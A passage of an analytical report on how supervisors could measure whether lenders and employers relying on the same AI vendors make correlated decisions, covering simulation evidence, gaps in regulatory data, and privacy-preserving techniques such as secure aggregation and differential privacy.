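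A supervisor that only counts common vendors is assuming that R is the identity matrix, which means that any two clients of one vendor always get the same answer and that different vendors' answers are unrelated. Both assumptions can be badly wrong. Tailoring can bring the correlation between clients of one vendor far below 1, as it seems to have done at pymetrics. In the example of two lenders that bought their scores from FICO and VantageScore, a count of common vendors would give a correlation of zero, when the actual figure was about 0.77.

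The expected correlation has the same form as the weighted overlap in the fire-sale model, with R in place of the price impacts. But Greenwood and colleagues assume that selling one asset moves only that asset's price, so they need only one number per asset. For vendors, the numbers that link different columns may matter most. The supervisor could estimate them by giving each vendor's tool the same test cases.

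Cosine similarity can overstate the correlation between firms' decisions. Two lenders that each split their applications evenly among the same ten vendors have a cosine similarity of 1. But if they choose a vendor at random for each applicant and the vendors' decisions are unrelated, the expected correlation is 0.1, because both lenders will use the same vendor for one applicant in ten. If both lenders instead average all ten vendors' scores for every applicant, they will give each applicant the same score, and a similarity of 1 is right. The supervisor therefore has to know how a firm combines its vendors, as well as which ones it uses.

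A supervisor will often know only the vendors' market shares. Analysts have the same difficulty with banks, and *Assessing systemic risk due to fire sales spillover through maximum entropy network* (2015) belongs to a line of work that reconstructs individual holdings from the totals for each bank and each asset. Applied to vendors, the simplest form of this approach would give every lender the same mix of vendors as the whole market. Every pair of lenders would then have an overlap equal to the concentration index (the sum of the vendors' squared market shares).

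Suppose five of ten equally large lenders use only vendor A and the other five use only vendor B. The concentration index is 0.5, so the reconstruction gives every pair an overlap of 0.5. The actual overlap is 1 within each group and 0 between the groups. The reconstruction gets the overall average right, provided that the average includes each lender's overlap with itself, but it doesn't show the two groups of identical lenders.

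### How many independent AI advisers are there?

The same reasoning lies behind Kohli's estimate that AI agents managing people's investments behave like about 2.0 independent investors. In Kohli's model, any two providers' models have the same correlation, ρ, with each other, and a share h of the variation in each agent's views comes from the client's own circumstances. If H is the concentration index, the average correlation between two agents' views is

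(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

With very many clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is 1 divided by this figure. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and takes ρ as 0.48 from the experiment by Ross and colleagues on language models as traders. Kohli uses two values for H, based on the current concentration of worldwide chatbot use and of spending by companies that build on providers' models. In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use, which gives an index of 0.66. Spending was more evenly spread, with an index of about 0.28.

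| Concentration index | Average correlation | Effective number | Effective number if providers' models were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 (consumer chatbots) | 0.49 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.28 (company spending) | 0.38 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Near 0 (perfect diversity) | 0.29 | 3.5 | No limit |

The last column sets ρ to zero, the assumption behind counting providers alone. With ρ at zero, moving from the consumer market's concentration to the company market's would more than double the effective number, whereas in Kohli's calculation it rises by about a third.

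The results depend heavily on inputs that are hard to measure. The correlation of 0.48 comes from seven models in one trading experiment. Kohli also considers 0.78, the correlation between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. At 0.78, the effective number would be 1.8 at the consumer market's concentration and only 2.1 with perfect diversity.

The share of views that comes from clients' own circumstances matters even more, and Kohli gives no measurement of it. At the consumer market's concentration, the effective number is 1.5 if that share is 0.2 and 6.1 if it is 0.8. A supervisor applying the formula to lenders would have the same problem, because they would need to know how far each lender's own rules and staff change the vendor's recommendation.

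### Does concentration predict losses?

Kohli then tested whether such measures could forecast the size of the worst falls that agents cause in simulated markets. The agents hold 20 US shares, form views, adjust their portfolios and sell automatically when volatility or losses pass a limit. Their trades move prices. Kohli defined the size of the worst falls as the five-day fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded.

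Kohli generated 240 markets that differed in the agents' share of the market, the number of providers and other features. Each ran for five years. Every measure came from the first half of a market's history and served to forecast the second half. Kohli fitted the forecasts on 160 markets and tested them on the other 80:

| Measure | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
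| Volatility of the agents' combined trades | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation between agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration of providers | −0.01 |

An R² of −0.01 means that the forecasts were slightly worse than always guessing the average. The fragility index is the product of three quantities: the volatility of share prices, an estimate of how far trades move those prices, and the square root of the volatility of the agents' combined trades. The index then adjusts for how strongly the agents react to price falls, but it did equally well without this adjustment.

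According to Kohli, concentration failed because views mostly move money from one share to another. An agent that likes one company sells another to buy it, so even identical views cause little net selling. Market-wide falls occurred when automatic rules made many agents cut risk at the same time. Replacing the consumer market's providers with ten equal ones changed the size of the worst falls by 0.2%, well within the margin of error. The combination of varying the rules' thresholds from client to client, spreading sales over five days and capping the agents' total daily trades reduced the worst falls by 63%. This suggests that supervisors should record firms' cut-offs and automatic rules as carefully as the names of their vendors.

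A correlation also does not measure how much money is involved, which may be why the correlation between trades was such a poor predictor. Agents that all trade alike can do little damage if they own only 1% of the market. Likewise, a correlation of 0.3 among lenders with 5% of all mortgages matters much less to the economy than the same correlation among lenders with 80%.

Concentration did matter when a single provider went wrong. Kohli gave some agents a falsely pessimistic reading of the news for five days. Share prices fell by up to 1.05% when the faulty provider served about 80% of the agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. If every provider had the same fault, concentration made almost no difference.

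Kohli also concludes that diverse models would reduce crowding, in which many clients pile into or out of the same shares, but the effect was small. Diversifying providers reduced crowding by about 5% when agents traded strongly on their views, and by about 1%, within the margin of error, when they traded more cautiously.

All of this evidence comes from one author's simulation of trading, not of lending or hiring. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulated markets also use the same relationship between trades and prices that the fragility index assumes, which gave the index an advantage it might not have in a real market. An index of combined trades also has no equivalent for measuring same-person correlation, because total refusals can stay flat while every lender refuses the same people.

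### A risk that does not average out

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee study groups of AI agents that rely on one foundation model. They prove that part of the risk remains however large the group becomes.

For example, suppose that each of 100 lenders has its own model, with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, independently of the others. On average, one lender a year is affected, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 lenders use the same model, the average is still one a year, but there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected at once. In the worst 1% of years, failures affect about 4% of lenders with separate models and 100% of lenders with a shared one. With 1,000 lenders, the 4% falls to about 2% and the 100% does not change.

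Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that regulators should limit dependence on any one foundation model in advance. Kohli partly disagrees, because diversifying providers did not reduce market-wide selling in the simulations. Both results can hold if a shared model matters most when it fails outright, as in the simulation of false news, and automatic rules matter most otherwise.

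Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents can become correlated without a common model. If agents copy one another more under stress, they will act alike even if each has a different vendor. A matrix of vendors would miss this, as it would have missed the similarity between the funds in 2007. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how large either effect is, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating them from real data as the central open problem.

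### What does not carry over

The fire-sale model relies on reported holdings. The EBA published European banks' exposures by asset class, and US bank holding companies file detailed balance sheets every quarter. By contrast, firms rarely report what share of their decisions each AI vendor's tool influences. Such a report would also be harder to interpret because, unlike a government bond, a vendor's product may differ from one client to the next in how it behaves.

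The measurement of spillovers between banks also relies on prices, which pass losses from one bank to another. A refusal has no price, and one lender's refusal barely affects what the next lender thinks of the applicant. To measure correlation among lenders' decisions about the same person, the supervisor can therefore borrow the matrix and the overlap, but not the spillovers.

Correlated decisions in mortgage lending are closer to a fire sale. If many lenders tighten their lending standards in the same month because of one vendor's update, fewer people can buy homes and house prices may fall. That would reduce the value of the collateral behind every lender's existing loans, including those of lenders that do not use the vendor. The supervisor could apply the whole model here, with houses as the asset.

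Prices also make the model's inputs easier to estimate. Analysts can infer the price impact of selling a bond from past trades. To estimate the correlation between two vendors' tools, they have to run tests, and an update to either tool can make the estimate out of date.

Finally, analysts of banks' common exposures can check their results against prices and later events. Greenwood and colleagues compared their estimates with banks' share prices. Duarte and Eisenbach found that banks that were more vulnerable at the end of 2004 received more government capital during the financial crisis. A supervisor that estimated lenders' correlations from their vendors would have no comparable check unless it linked applicants' outcomes across at least some of the lenders.

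## What data do supervisors hold, and what is missing?

A supervisor needs three kinds of record about the same cases to find out whether firms refuse the same people and whether a vendor is the reason. Decision records show who applied to each firm, when, and with what result. Model records show which tool and version assessed each applicant. Identity records show when applicants at different firms are the same person. Without model records, a supervisor could measure correlation but not attribute it to a vendor.

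No public authority appears to hold all three for any market, although most of the information exists somewhere:

| | The firm | The vendor | Credit bureaus | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Its own | Scores and recommendations, but rarely the final decision | Enquiries and new loans, but not refusals | Some lending decisions |
| Model and version | The product it bought, often without the version or base model | Yes, for its own products | Their own scores | Very little |
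| Same person at several firms | No | Sometimes, among its own clients | Yes, for credit | Some borrowers |

The records also have to last long enough for a supervisor to combine them. US lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, and private employers must keep job applications for a year. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum of only six months for the logs of high-risk tools. A supervisor investigating a year-old update might therefore find every decision but no record of which version of the tool contributed to each one.

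### What financial authorities collect

The 2025 study by the Financial Stability Board is the best source on what financial authorities know. The Board surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected some data on firms' use of AI, mainly through surveys. Most surveys and reporting exercises were voluntary and irregular. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. If a vendor updates its model every quarter, even an annual survey will miss most versions.

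Few authorities collected anything on correlations, and some of those that did only asked firms to rank herding against other risks from AI. The answers are firms' opinions about herding, which they can't observe.

The Board proposes indicators for each of the risks it considers. For correlations, it writes that direct indicators, such as a measure of how AI models interact, "are not currently available". It offers three proxies instead:

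- the number of firms using each widely used pre-trained model, along with the models' features and training data
- statistical links between the use of AI and the volatility or correlation of asset prices
- how much autonomy AI models have in trading, credit decisions and asset allocation.

The number of firms using a model does not show what they use it for. If eight of ten banks report the same model, seven of them may be using it to summarise documents and only one to assess borrowers. Asset prices reflect everyone's trades, so they are weak evidence about any one vendor, as the studies of ChatGPT outages showed. Information about a tool's autonomy indicates how often staff could correct it, but a supervisor would also need to know how often they actually correct it.

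All three proxies concern markets. The Board uses "market correlations" to mean herding, sudden shortages of liquidity and similar dangers to the financial system. An authority could adopt all three indicators and still not know how many people are refused by every lender.

Inconsistent labels make the counts even less reliable. Some firms reported vendor models they had modified as "third-party", while others called such models "internally developed". Suppose six of ten lenders use adapted versions of one vendor's model, but three of the six call theirs internal. Fifteen pairs of lenders share the vendor, but the supervisor's list shows only three of them. The other 12 are counted in the comparison group, with the pairs that don't share the vendor. If the true correlation is 0.4 for pairs that share the vendor and 0.2 for the rest, the comparison group's average rises to 0.26, and the vendor's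 apparent effect falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

Authorities that the Board interviewed preferred rules that apply to all technologies, so they collect much of their information on AI vendors through general reports about suppliers and operational incidents. It can be hard to tell which entries in these reports involve AI. The authorities' surveys also generally go to financial firms rather than to the vendors, which know the most about the models.

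### What changed in 2026

The Financial Stability Board followed up with recommendations for firms. In its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Board acknowledged that common models can align firms' behaviour and that vendors may change their models without adequate notice. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version of 15 October sets out 12 voluntary practices, including keeping records of AI use and managing dependence on outside providers.

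Better records within firms would help a supervisor that asked for them, but the practices don't require anyone to report them. Even a conscientious firm's records may be incomplete, because staff sometimes use AI tools without permission, which the draft calls "shadow AI".

The Bank of England has published some of the most detailed figures. Its *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of responding firms were using AI, and that a third of their uses came from third parties. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

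Depending on how the three providers divide that 44%, the concentration index could range from about 0.06 to 0.19. The 44% is also a share of the providers that firms named, not of the decisions they made, so a provider that helps assess every loan application could count the same as one that drafts emails.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Bank's deputy governor wrote that the next edition of the survey was due in 2026 (Breeden, 2026). The Bank is also working with authorities abroad on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. Simulations can show which conditions are dangerous, but the Bank would need data from firms to know whether those conditions exist in the UK.

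The Bank of England's AI consortium has faced the same lack of data. According to the Bank, members studying concentration had to rely on a survey of their own professional network for the June meeting, and they called for a shared understanding of which AI providers firms use. The Bank's February minutes record that the same group discussed how little firms can see of their vendors' model design and update schedules. Even a compulsory survey of firms would therefore leave gaps in the model records.

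The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also helped produce the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre says the report responds to an "empirical blind spot" and lists dependence on critical third parties among the emerging risks to the financial system.

### What each law captures

Several laws require firms or vendors to supply some of the data a supervisor would need to measure correlated decisions, but none was written for that purpose.

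| Source | Decisions | Model | Same person at several firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU register of technology contracts | No | Supplier and type of service | No |
| UK critical third parties regime | No | Only for designated suppliers, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools | Tool's logs, on request | Yes, on request | No |
| US mortgage applications (HMDA) | Yes | Credit score and underwriting system | Only by inference |
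| US loan-level data from large banks | Only loans the banks made | Credit scores, but not the full decision process | Not directly |
| Euro-area data on loans to companies | Only loans the banks made | No | Yes, for companies |
| US workforce reports (EEO-1) | No | No | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Selection rates by group | The tool, but seldom its components | No |

#### Contracts and critical providers

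Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Authorities collect these registers. Each register must identify the suppliers, the type of service and the business function it supports. For critical or important functions, it must also list the main subcontractors.

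The standard list of services has categories such as data analysis and software as a service, but none for AI. A supervisor could learn from the registers, for example, that 40 banks have contracts with the same software company, but not whether the software helps to decide on loans, which version each bank runs or what share of applicants the software assesses.

EU authorities used the registers to designate 19 critical providers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg. The legal criteria concern how badly a provider's failure would disrupt finance and how easily firms could replace it, so they are better suited to finding vendors whose outages would be dangerous than vendors whose products make firms' decisions more alike.

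The UK's regime has a similar purpose. In July 2026 it brought Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under financial oversight (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*) because their disruption or failure could affect financial stability and services that millions of people use (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury named five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, for a total of nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

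BlackRock sells other investors Aladdin, a system for managing portfolios and measuring risk, so with its addition the regime covers at least one company whose software can influence what its clients decide. But Breeden explained that an AI provider would qualify if the failure or disruption of its services threatened financial stability. A vendor whose tool worked without interruption while 30 lenders used it to refuse the same people would not obviously meet that test.

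Designation could still help with measurement. Regulators can demand information from a designated company, so they could ask when it updated a product and which clients received the update. Supervisors need those dates to look for a simultaneous jump in clients' refusals.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies tools for recruiting staff and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud from that category, so it will produce much less information about compliance departments than about lenders and employers.

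Vendors of high-risk tools will have to draw up technical documentation that describes any pre-trained systems from third parties and how the vendor used or modified them. This is the clearest legal way to find out which base model a tool uses. The tools must also log events automatically. For most banks, the financial supervisor will enforce the rules and be able to request the documents.

The EU AI Act does not produce a list of each vendor's clients. Vendors must enter high-risk tools in an EU database, but private firms that use the tools generally do not have to register. The tools' logs need not include the firm's final decision or a code that identifies the same applicant elsewhere. A supervisor would have to ask each firm for its logs and match them to its decisions.

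The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

#### Mortgage and loan data

The US mortgage data that lenders report under HMDA come closest to what a supervisor needs. Most large lenders must report the outcome of each application, the reasons for any denial, the name and version of the credit-scoring model they relied on, and the automated underwriting system they used. A regulator can already group lenders by these tools and compare their decisions on applicants with similar incomes and debts.

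The scheme collects incomplete information about models. A vendor's tool that is neither a credit score nor an underwriting system may not appear, and lenders may answer "internal proprietary system". Lenders that make fewer than 500 mortgages a year can generally leave these fields out.

The data also contain no name or personal identification number. Regulators receive the property's address, which the public version omits. Two applications for the same house within a few weeks, from people of the same age, sex and income, almost certainly come from the same borrower. Matching by address fails when someone applies for a different house after a refusal, and many preapproval requests have no address. A supervisor would therefore miss some of the people with several refusals, whom it most needs to find.

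The Federal Reserve also collects monthly data on individual mortgages and credit cards from the largest banks. These data leave out the applications that the banks refused, so they show correlated losses and credit limits but not systemic rejection.

The European Central Bank's AnaCredit database covers loans of at least €25,000 to companies and other organisations. Like Spain's loan register, it uses the same identifier for a borrower at every bank. It also contains some banks' own estimates of the borrower's probability of default. A supervisor could therefore correlate several banks' estimates for the same company every month. The Basel Committee had to run a special exercise to do this once. The supervisor would have to get the names of the models from the banks, and the database does not cover loans to individuals.

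#### Hiring data

Employment regulators have much less data. The EEO-1 form, which US private employers with at least 100 staff file every year, gives the number of employees by job category, sex and race. It does not cover applicants, so it cannot show whom an employer turned down.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must publish a summary of a bias audit from the past year, including selection rates by sex and race. Employers or vendors post the summaries on their own websites, and the law does not require them to send copies to the city. Someone could collect the summaries to compile a rough list of employers that use the same product.

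The list would be incomplete, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. The summaries also can't show whether two employers rejected the same people.

### Why the gaps persist

Supervisors lack the power to inspect many vendors. A 1962 law lets US bank regulators examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but the regulator of credit unions has no such power over their suppliers. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment-discrimination law, can demand evidence when it investigates a charge of discrimination, but it has no general power to inspect hiring vendors in search of patterns. The pymetrics researchers got their data through a voluntary agreement.

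Even a supervisor with authority may ask the wrong company. Suppose a bank buys loan software from a reseller, which gets its risk score from another vendor, which adapted a third company's foundation model. The bank's contract names only the reseller. A rival bank with a different reseller could depend on the same foundation model, yet the two banks' contracts would have no name in common. If the vendor downloaded an openly available model, it may have no contract with the developer that anyone could register. The Financial Stability Board points out that pre-trained models often involve no formal contract.

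Trade secrecy is probably a smaller obstacle to measurement than it seems. Supervisors can generally handle confidential information, and to measure correlation they only need to know whether two firms' tools are the same or have a common base. An identifier would be enough for this, without the model's internal parameters or source code. Secrecy matters more for outsiders, because confidentiality rules can prevent a supervisor from sharing the data with researchers or another agency.

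Restrictions on personal data are harder to avoid. In the EU, an authority would need a legal basis to link individuals' applications and could collect only the data needed for that purpose. In the US, the CFPB has broad power to monitor consumer finance, but Congress barred it from using that power to gather or analyse consumers' personally identifiable financial information. It would need some other power to link people across lenders.

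Imperfect links also distort the results. Suppose 5% of each lender's records contain an error that prevents a match. With five lenders, the chance that all five of a person's records match is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the supervisor will miss about 23% of the people whom every lender refused. If errors are random, the pairwise correlation among correctly linked people will still be right. Wrongly linking two different people lowers the measured correlation if their outcomes are unrelated. If 10% of linked pairs are wrong in this way, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.27.

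Errors in linking records are unlikely to be random. People who have recently moved, changed their name or arrived from abroad are harder to match, and lenders may also refuse them more often. A supervisor should therefore report how many records it could not link and whether refusals were more common among them.

Supervisory data are also split among agencies with different mandates. In the US, several federal agencies and the states supervise lenders, while employment regulators oversee hiring. If one foundation model underlay tools in both fields, no single agency would see all the decisions it influenced. The Board encourages financial authorities to share data with one another and exchange information with domestic non-financial authorities. That would help only if they all recorded vendors and models in the same way, and the confusion over "internally developed" models suggests they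 do not.

### The smallest useful set of extra fields

Firms already record their applicants, the dates and their decisions. A supervisor could require three more fields for each decision to make both kinds of correlation measurable and traceable to a vendor.

1. A person code that is the same at every firm. It lets the supervisor count the people whom every firm refused without seeing their names. Cryptographic methods could let firms match people without pooling their records.

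2. A model code for each tool that influenced the decision. The vendor would register every version once, with its release date, the underlying foundation model and the main sources of training data. A firm that adapted a model itself would register its own version, so it would no longer matter whether the firm called the model internal. Two tools with different codes but the same registered base would show a link that the firms' contracts conceal.

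3. The tool's score or recommendation before staff or the firm's own rules changed the outcome. Without it, the supervisor could not tell a vendor whose clients usually overrule it from one whose tool gives each client different answers.

The model code is enough to measure co-movement over time. Each firm would report monthly how many applications it decided and how many it refused under each code, with no personal data. The supervisor could then make the before-and-after comparison described earlier whenever a vendor released a new version.

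The supervisor also needs an independent measure of applicants' risk, which the three fields don't include. Mortgage lenders already report applicants' income and debts, but employers have no equivalent, so hiring would need an additional measure of applicants' quality.

The supervisor can collect a sample of decisions instead of all of them, provided that every lender samples the same people. Suppose a million people applied to both of two lenders. If each lender sent a random 1% of its applications, only about 100 people would be in both samples (0.01² of a million). If both lenders sent the records of everyone whose person code ended in 00, the amount of data would be the same, but about 10,000 people would be in both samples.

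Mortgages would be the easiest place to start in the US. Lenders already report each applicant's income and credit score, the underwriting system's result and the outcome of the application to federal regulators. The supervisor would have to add a code identifying each applicant and extend the existing model fields to cover other vendors' tools and the models those tools are built on.

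## Can correlation be measured without pooling firms' records?

Cryptographic methods can calculate a statistic from several firms' records while each firm keeps its records to itself. This is fairly easy for co-movement over time, which can be calculated from totals, and harder for same-person correlation, which requires matching people across firms. To count the people every lender refuses, a supervisor could instead demand all the lenders' files and match them itself, but it may lack the legal power, and a single database of everyone's refusals would attract thieves.

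### Four techniques

Secure multi-party computation covers methods that let organisations run an agreed calculation on their combined data. Ricciato's *Multi-Party Secure Private Computing and Quality* defines such systems as ones in which the organisations never reveal their input data to each other or to an outsider. A supervisor learns only the result.

Secure aggregation is the simplest case, in which the result is a sum. Suppose three lenders refuse 200, 300 and 250 applicants in a month, and the supervisor should learn only the total. Each pair of lenders agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. The arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, so 10,000 becomes 0 and −1 becomes 9,999.

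| Lender | Refusals | Random numbers | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | + 6,120 + 1,845 | 8,165 |
| B | 300 | − 6,120 + 9,030 | 3,210 |
| C | 250 | − 1,845 − 9,030 | 9,375 |

The reported figures add up to 20,750, which is 750 on the dial. The random numbers cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Lender A was equally likely to report 8,165 whether it had refused 5 people or 900.

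This is a slightly simplified version of a protocol by Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*. They prove that the protocol reveals only the total if everyone follows the rules. It needs at least three firms, because with only two, each could find the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

Two lenders, for example, can use private set intersection to compare their lists of refused applicants and count the people on both without learning who they are. Each lender scrambles its list with a secret key, shuffles it and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of the keys doesn't affect the final code, so a person on both lists has the same code in each. The lenders then count the matching codes.

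Four such counts are enough to calculate phi, the correlation between two lenders' decisions. If 10,000 people applied to both lenders, each lender refused 2,000 of them and 880 were refused by both, phi is 0.3. The supervisor would receive only these four numbers.

These techniques protect the records that go into a calculation, but the result can still reveal information about them. Differential privacy limits that risk by adding random noise to the result. Under this standard, adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The factor is about 1.65 if ε is 0.5 and about 55 if ε is 4, so a smaller ε means stricter privacy and more noise. Some versions, including the one Kohli uses, also allow a tiny probability, δ, of exceeding the limit.

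For a simple count of people, noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε is enough. If ε is 0.5, that noise falls between −6 and 6 in 95% of cases, whether the count is 20 or 20 million.

### Co-movement needs only sums

Kohli shows how to estimate the effective number of independent decision-makers from totals alone. The derivation concerns investors' trades but applies equally to lenders. Each lender takes its monthly change in refusal rate, subtracts its average monthly change, and divides by the standard deviation of its monthly changes. The result, z, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Secure aggregation then gives the supervisor S, the sum of all N lenders' z values for the month.

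Squaring S produces N squares, such as z₁², and N(N − 1) products of two different lenders' figures, such as z₁z₂. Each square averages 1, and each product averages the correlation between the two lenders. If ρ is the average pairwise correlation,

E[S²] = N + N(N − 1)ρ

Dividing N² by E[S²] gives N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ], which is the effective number. Here is an example with three lenders whose standardised changes are always 1 or −1:

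| Month | A | B | C | S | S² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 9 |

S² averages 5, so ρ is (5 − 3)/6 = 0.33 and the effective number is 9/5 = 1.8. These figures are correct, because A and B always move together and C is unrelated to either. But the supervisor could not tell from the totals which two lenders moved together.

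In months 1 and 4, the total reveals every lender's figure, since three lenders can total 3 only if all of them tightened. The lenders could prevent this by adding noise to each total. If the noise has a variance of 4, S² will average about 9 over a long period, and the supervisor can subtract 4 to recover the true value.

To look for a vendor's effect, the supervisor would need separate totals for the vendor's clients and for similar lenders that don't use the vendor. Each lender could also remove the effect of the economy before standardising, using a formula that the supervisor publishes. An average correlation is a poor guide to whether lenders make extreme changes together, so each lender could submit a second figure, 1 in any month when it tightened sharply and 0 otherwise. The total would be the number of lenders that tightened sharply that month.

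Kohli tested the method on simulated trading, using 1,260 daily totals with noise added to protect each client. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting (ε = 0.5), the median error in the effective number was 0.2%. With 10 million clients, it was 0.002%. These figures must include only the error that the noise adds, because by Kohli's formula 1,260 days of data have a sampling error of about 4%. Three years of monthly totals would have a sampling error of about 24%, even without noise.

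The noise reduces accuracy so little because it hides one client among 100,000. Using noise to hide one lender among 20 would make the estimate useless. By the same formula, if each lender's standardised figure is capped at 3, protecting it over 36 monthly totals (with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001) requires noise with a standard deviation of about 73, while the total itself would have a standard deviation of about 12 if ρ were 0.3. Supervisors would have to rely on secure aggregation to protect lenders, and use noise only to protect borrowers.

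Noise does more damage when someone has to act on a single day's total, because it can't be averaged out over years as it can in an estimate of correlation. Kohli also simulated a circuit breaker that limits AI agents' trading once their combined trades pass 20% of normal volume. With exact totals, the breaker reduced the worst falls by 41%. With 100,000 clients and ε at 0.5, noise triggered the breaker on an additional 23.4% of all days, and the reduction was only 24%. With a million clients, the breaker worked about as well as with exact totals.

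An alarm for vendors' updates would be less fragile because it can use plain counts. In the earlier example, five clients' combined refusals rose from 1,000 to 1,150 a week after an update. Even if every applicant had applied to all five, noise with ε at 0.5 would have a standard deviation of only 14 refusals.

### Matching people without naming them

Secure aggregation alone cannot count the people whom every lender refused, because that requires adding up each person's refusals across lenders. A supervisor could organise the count in six steps.

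1. **Agree on the table.** The supervisor fixes the period, the type of loan and the figures it will release. The lenders adopt one definition of refusal and write identifiers, such as tax numbers, in one format.

2. **Replace identities with keyed codes.** Each lender turns every identifier into a code, using a secret key that all the lenders share. Scrambling without a key would not protect anyone. There are at most a billion nine-digit US Social Security numbers, so a computer could scramble them all and look up any code. The lenders should use a new key for each exercise, so that nobody can link codes from different years.

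3. **Split each decision in two.** The lenders send the codes to two operators that do not have the key, such as the supervisor and the national statistics office. A refusal counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, but each operator gets only a random-looking share of that number. On a dial with ten positions, for example, a refusal might become 7 for one operator and 4 for the other, since 11 counts as 1.

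4. **Match the codes and add the shares.** Each operator adds up its shares for each code. For someone with three refusals, one operator might hold 8 and the other 5.

5. **Count the totals.** The operators then use secure multi-party computation to count how many people have no refusals, one refusal, and so on, without learning any one person's total.

6. **Release the counts and destroy the codes.** The supervisor receives the number of people whom 0, 1, 2 or more lenders refused, together with each lender's refusal rate. If people applied to different lenders, the operators should also calculate the independence baseline.

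In this design, the operators can still see that an unnamed person applied to lenders A, C and D. Running the matching itself inside a secure computation, using a form of private set intersection, would hide that too but take much more computing.

Keyed codes also make linking errors harder to repair. One wrong digit in a tax number produces a completely different code, so nobody can find and correct near matches. The supervisor should ask each lender to test its identifiers before the exercise, because missed matches can make one person with several refusals look like several people with one refusal each.

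### Small groups

The released table can reveal individuals' outcomes even if the protocol works perfectly. If the table shows that nobody received exactly one refusal, a lender knows that every applicant it refused was also refused elsewhere. If it shows that all 12 applicants from a small town had five refusals, anyone who knows that a neighbour applied learns that the neighbour was refused five times. Comparing two tables can also reveal an outcome. If a table shows 41 people with five refusals and a corrected version without one particular applicant shows 40, that applicant had five refusals.

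Statistical offices often hide counts below some minimum, such as 10. In a small market, this would remove the figure the supervisor most wants, and a reader can sometimes recover a hidden count by subtracting the others from the total. Adding noise to the counts is safer, but the noise is as large for small groups as for large ones. The next table gives the number of people whom all five lenders would refuse in the earlier examples, where each lender refuses 20%.

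| People who applied to all five | Independent | Beta-binomial, φ = 0.3 | Copying, φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 230 | 602 |
| 500 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

With 10,000 people, noise of up to 6 in either direction (ε = 0.5) hardly matters, and neither does noise of up to 30 (ε = 0.1). With 500 people, the stricter setting (ε = 0.1) could hide even the copying lenders, and with 100 people, the looser setting (ε = 0.5) could too. Each time the supervisor splits a market by vendor or by applicants' risk, the groups get smaller and the noise matters more.

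Repeated releases also weaken privacy. If the supervisor published a table for the previous 12 months every month, one application would appear in 12 tables. To keep the overall ε at 0.5, the supervisor would have to divide it among those tables, and the noise in each could then reach 72, so one table a year would be much more informative.

Noise can make small counts negative. The supervisor should keep the negative figures for its calculations rather than use counts published as zero in their place. At ε = 0.5, replacing negative counts with zero would add one person on average to every market where nobody was refused by all five lenders. Across 100 such markets, the supervisor would overcount by about 100 people.

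A supervisor that may lawfully see exact counts can leave those counts unaltered and add noise only to the figures it publishes. The law would then have to protect applicants from the supervisor itself.

### What trials have shown

Abbe and colleagues demonstrated secure aggregation on the real-estate loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from June 1986 to December 2010. Each bank's masked figures looked like noise, but they added up to the exact total in every quarter. The loan data were already public, so the demonstration tested the arithmetic, not banks' willingness to take part. The researchers expected banks to join such schemes voluntarily and pointed to Markit, a consortium that credit derivatives dealers formed in 2001 to pool confidential prices. But those dealers got useful prices in return, whereas lenders would gain little from learning that they refuse the same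 people.

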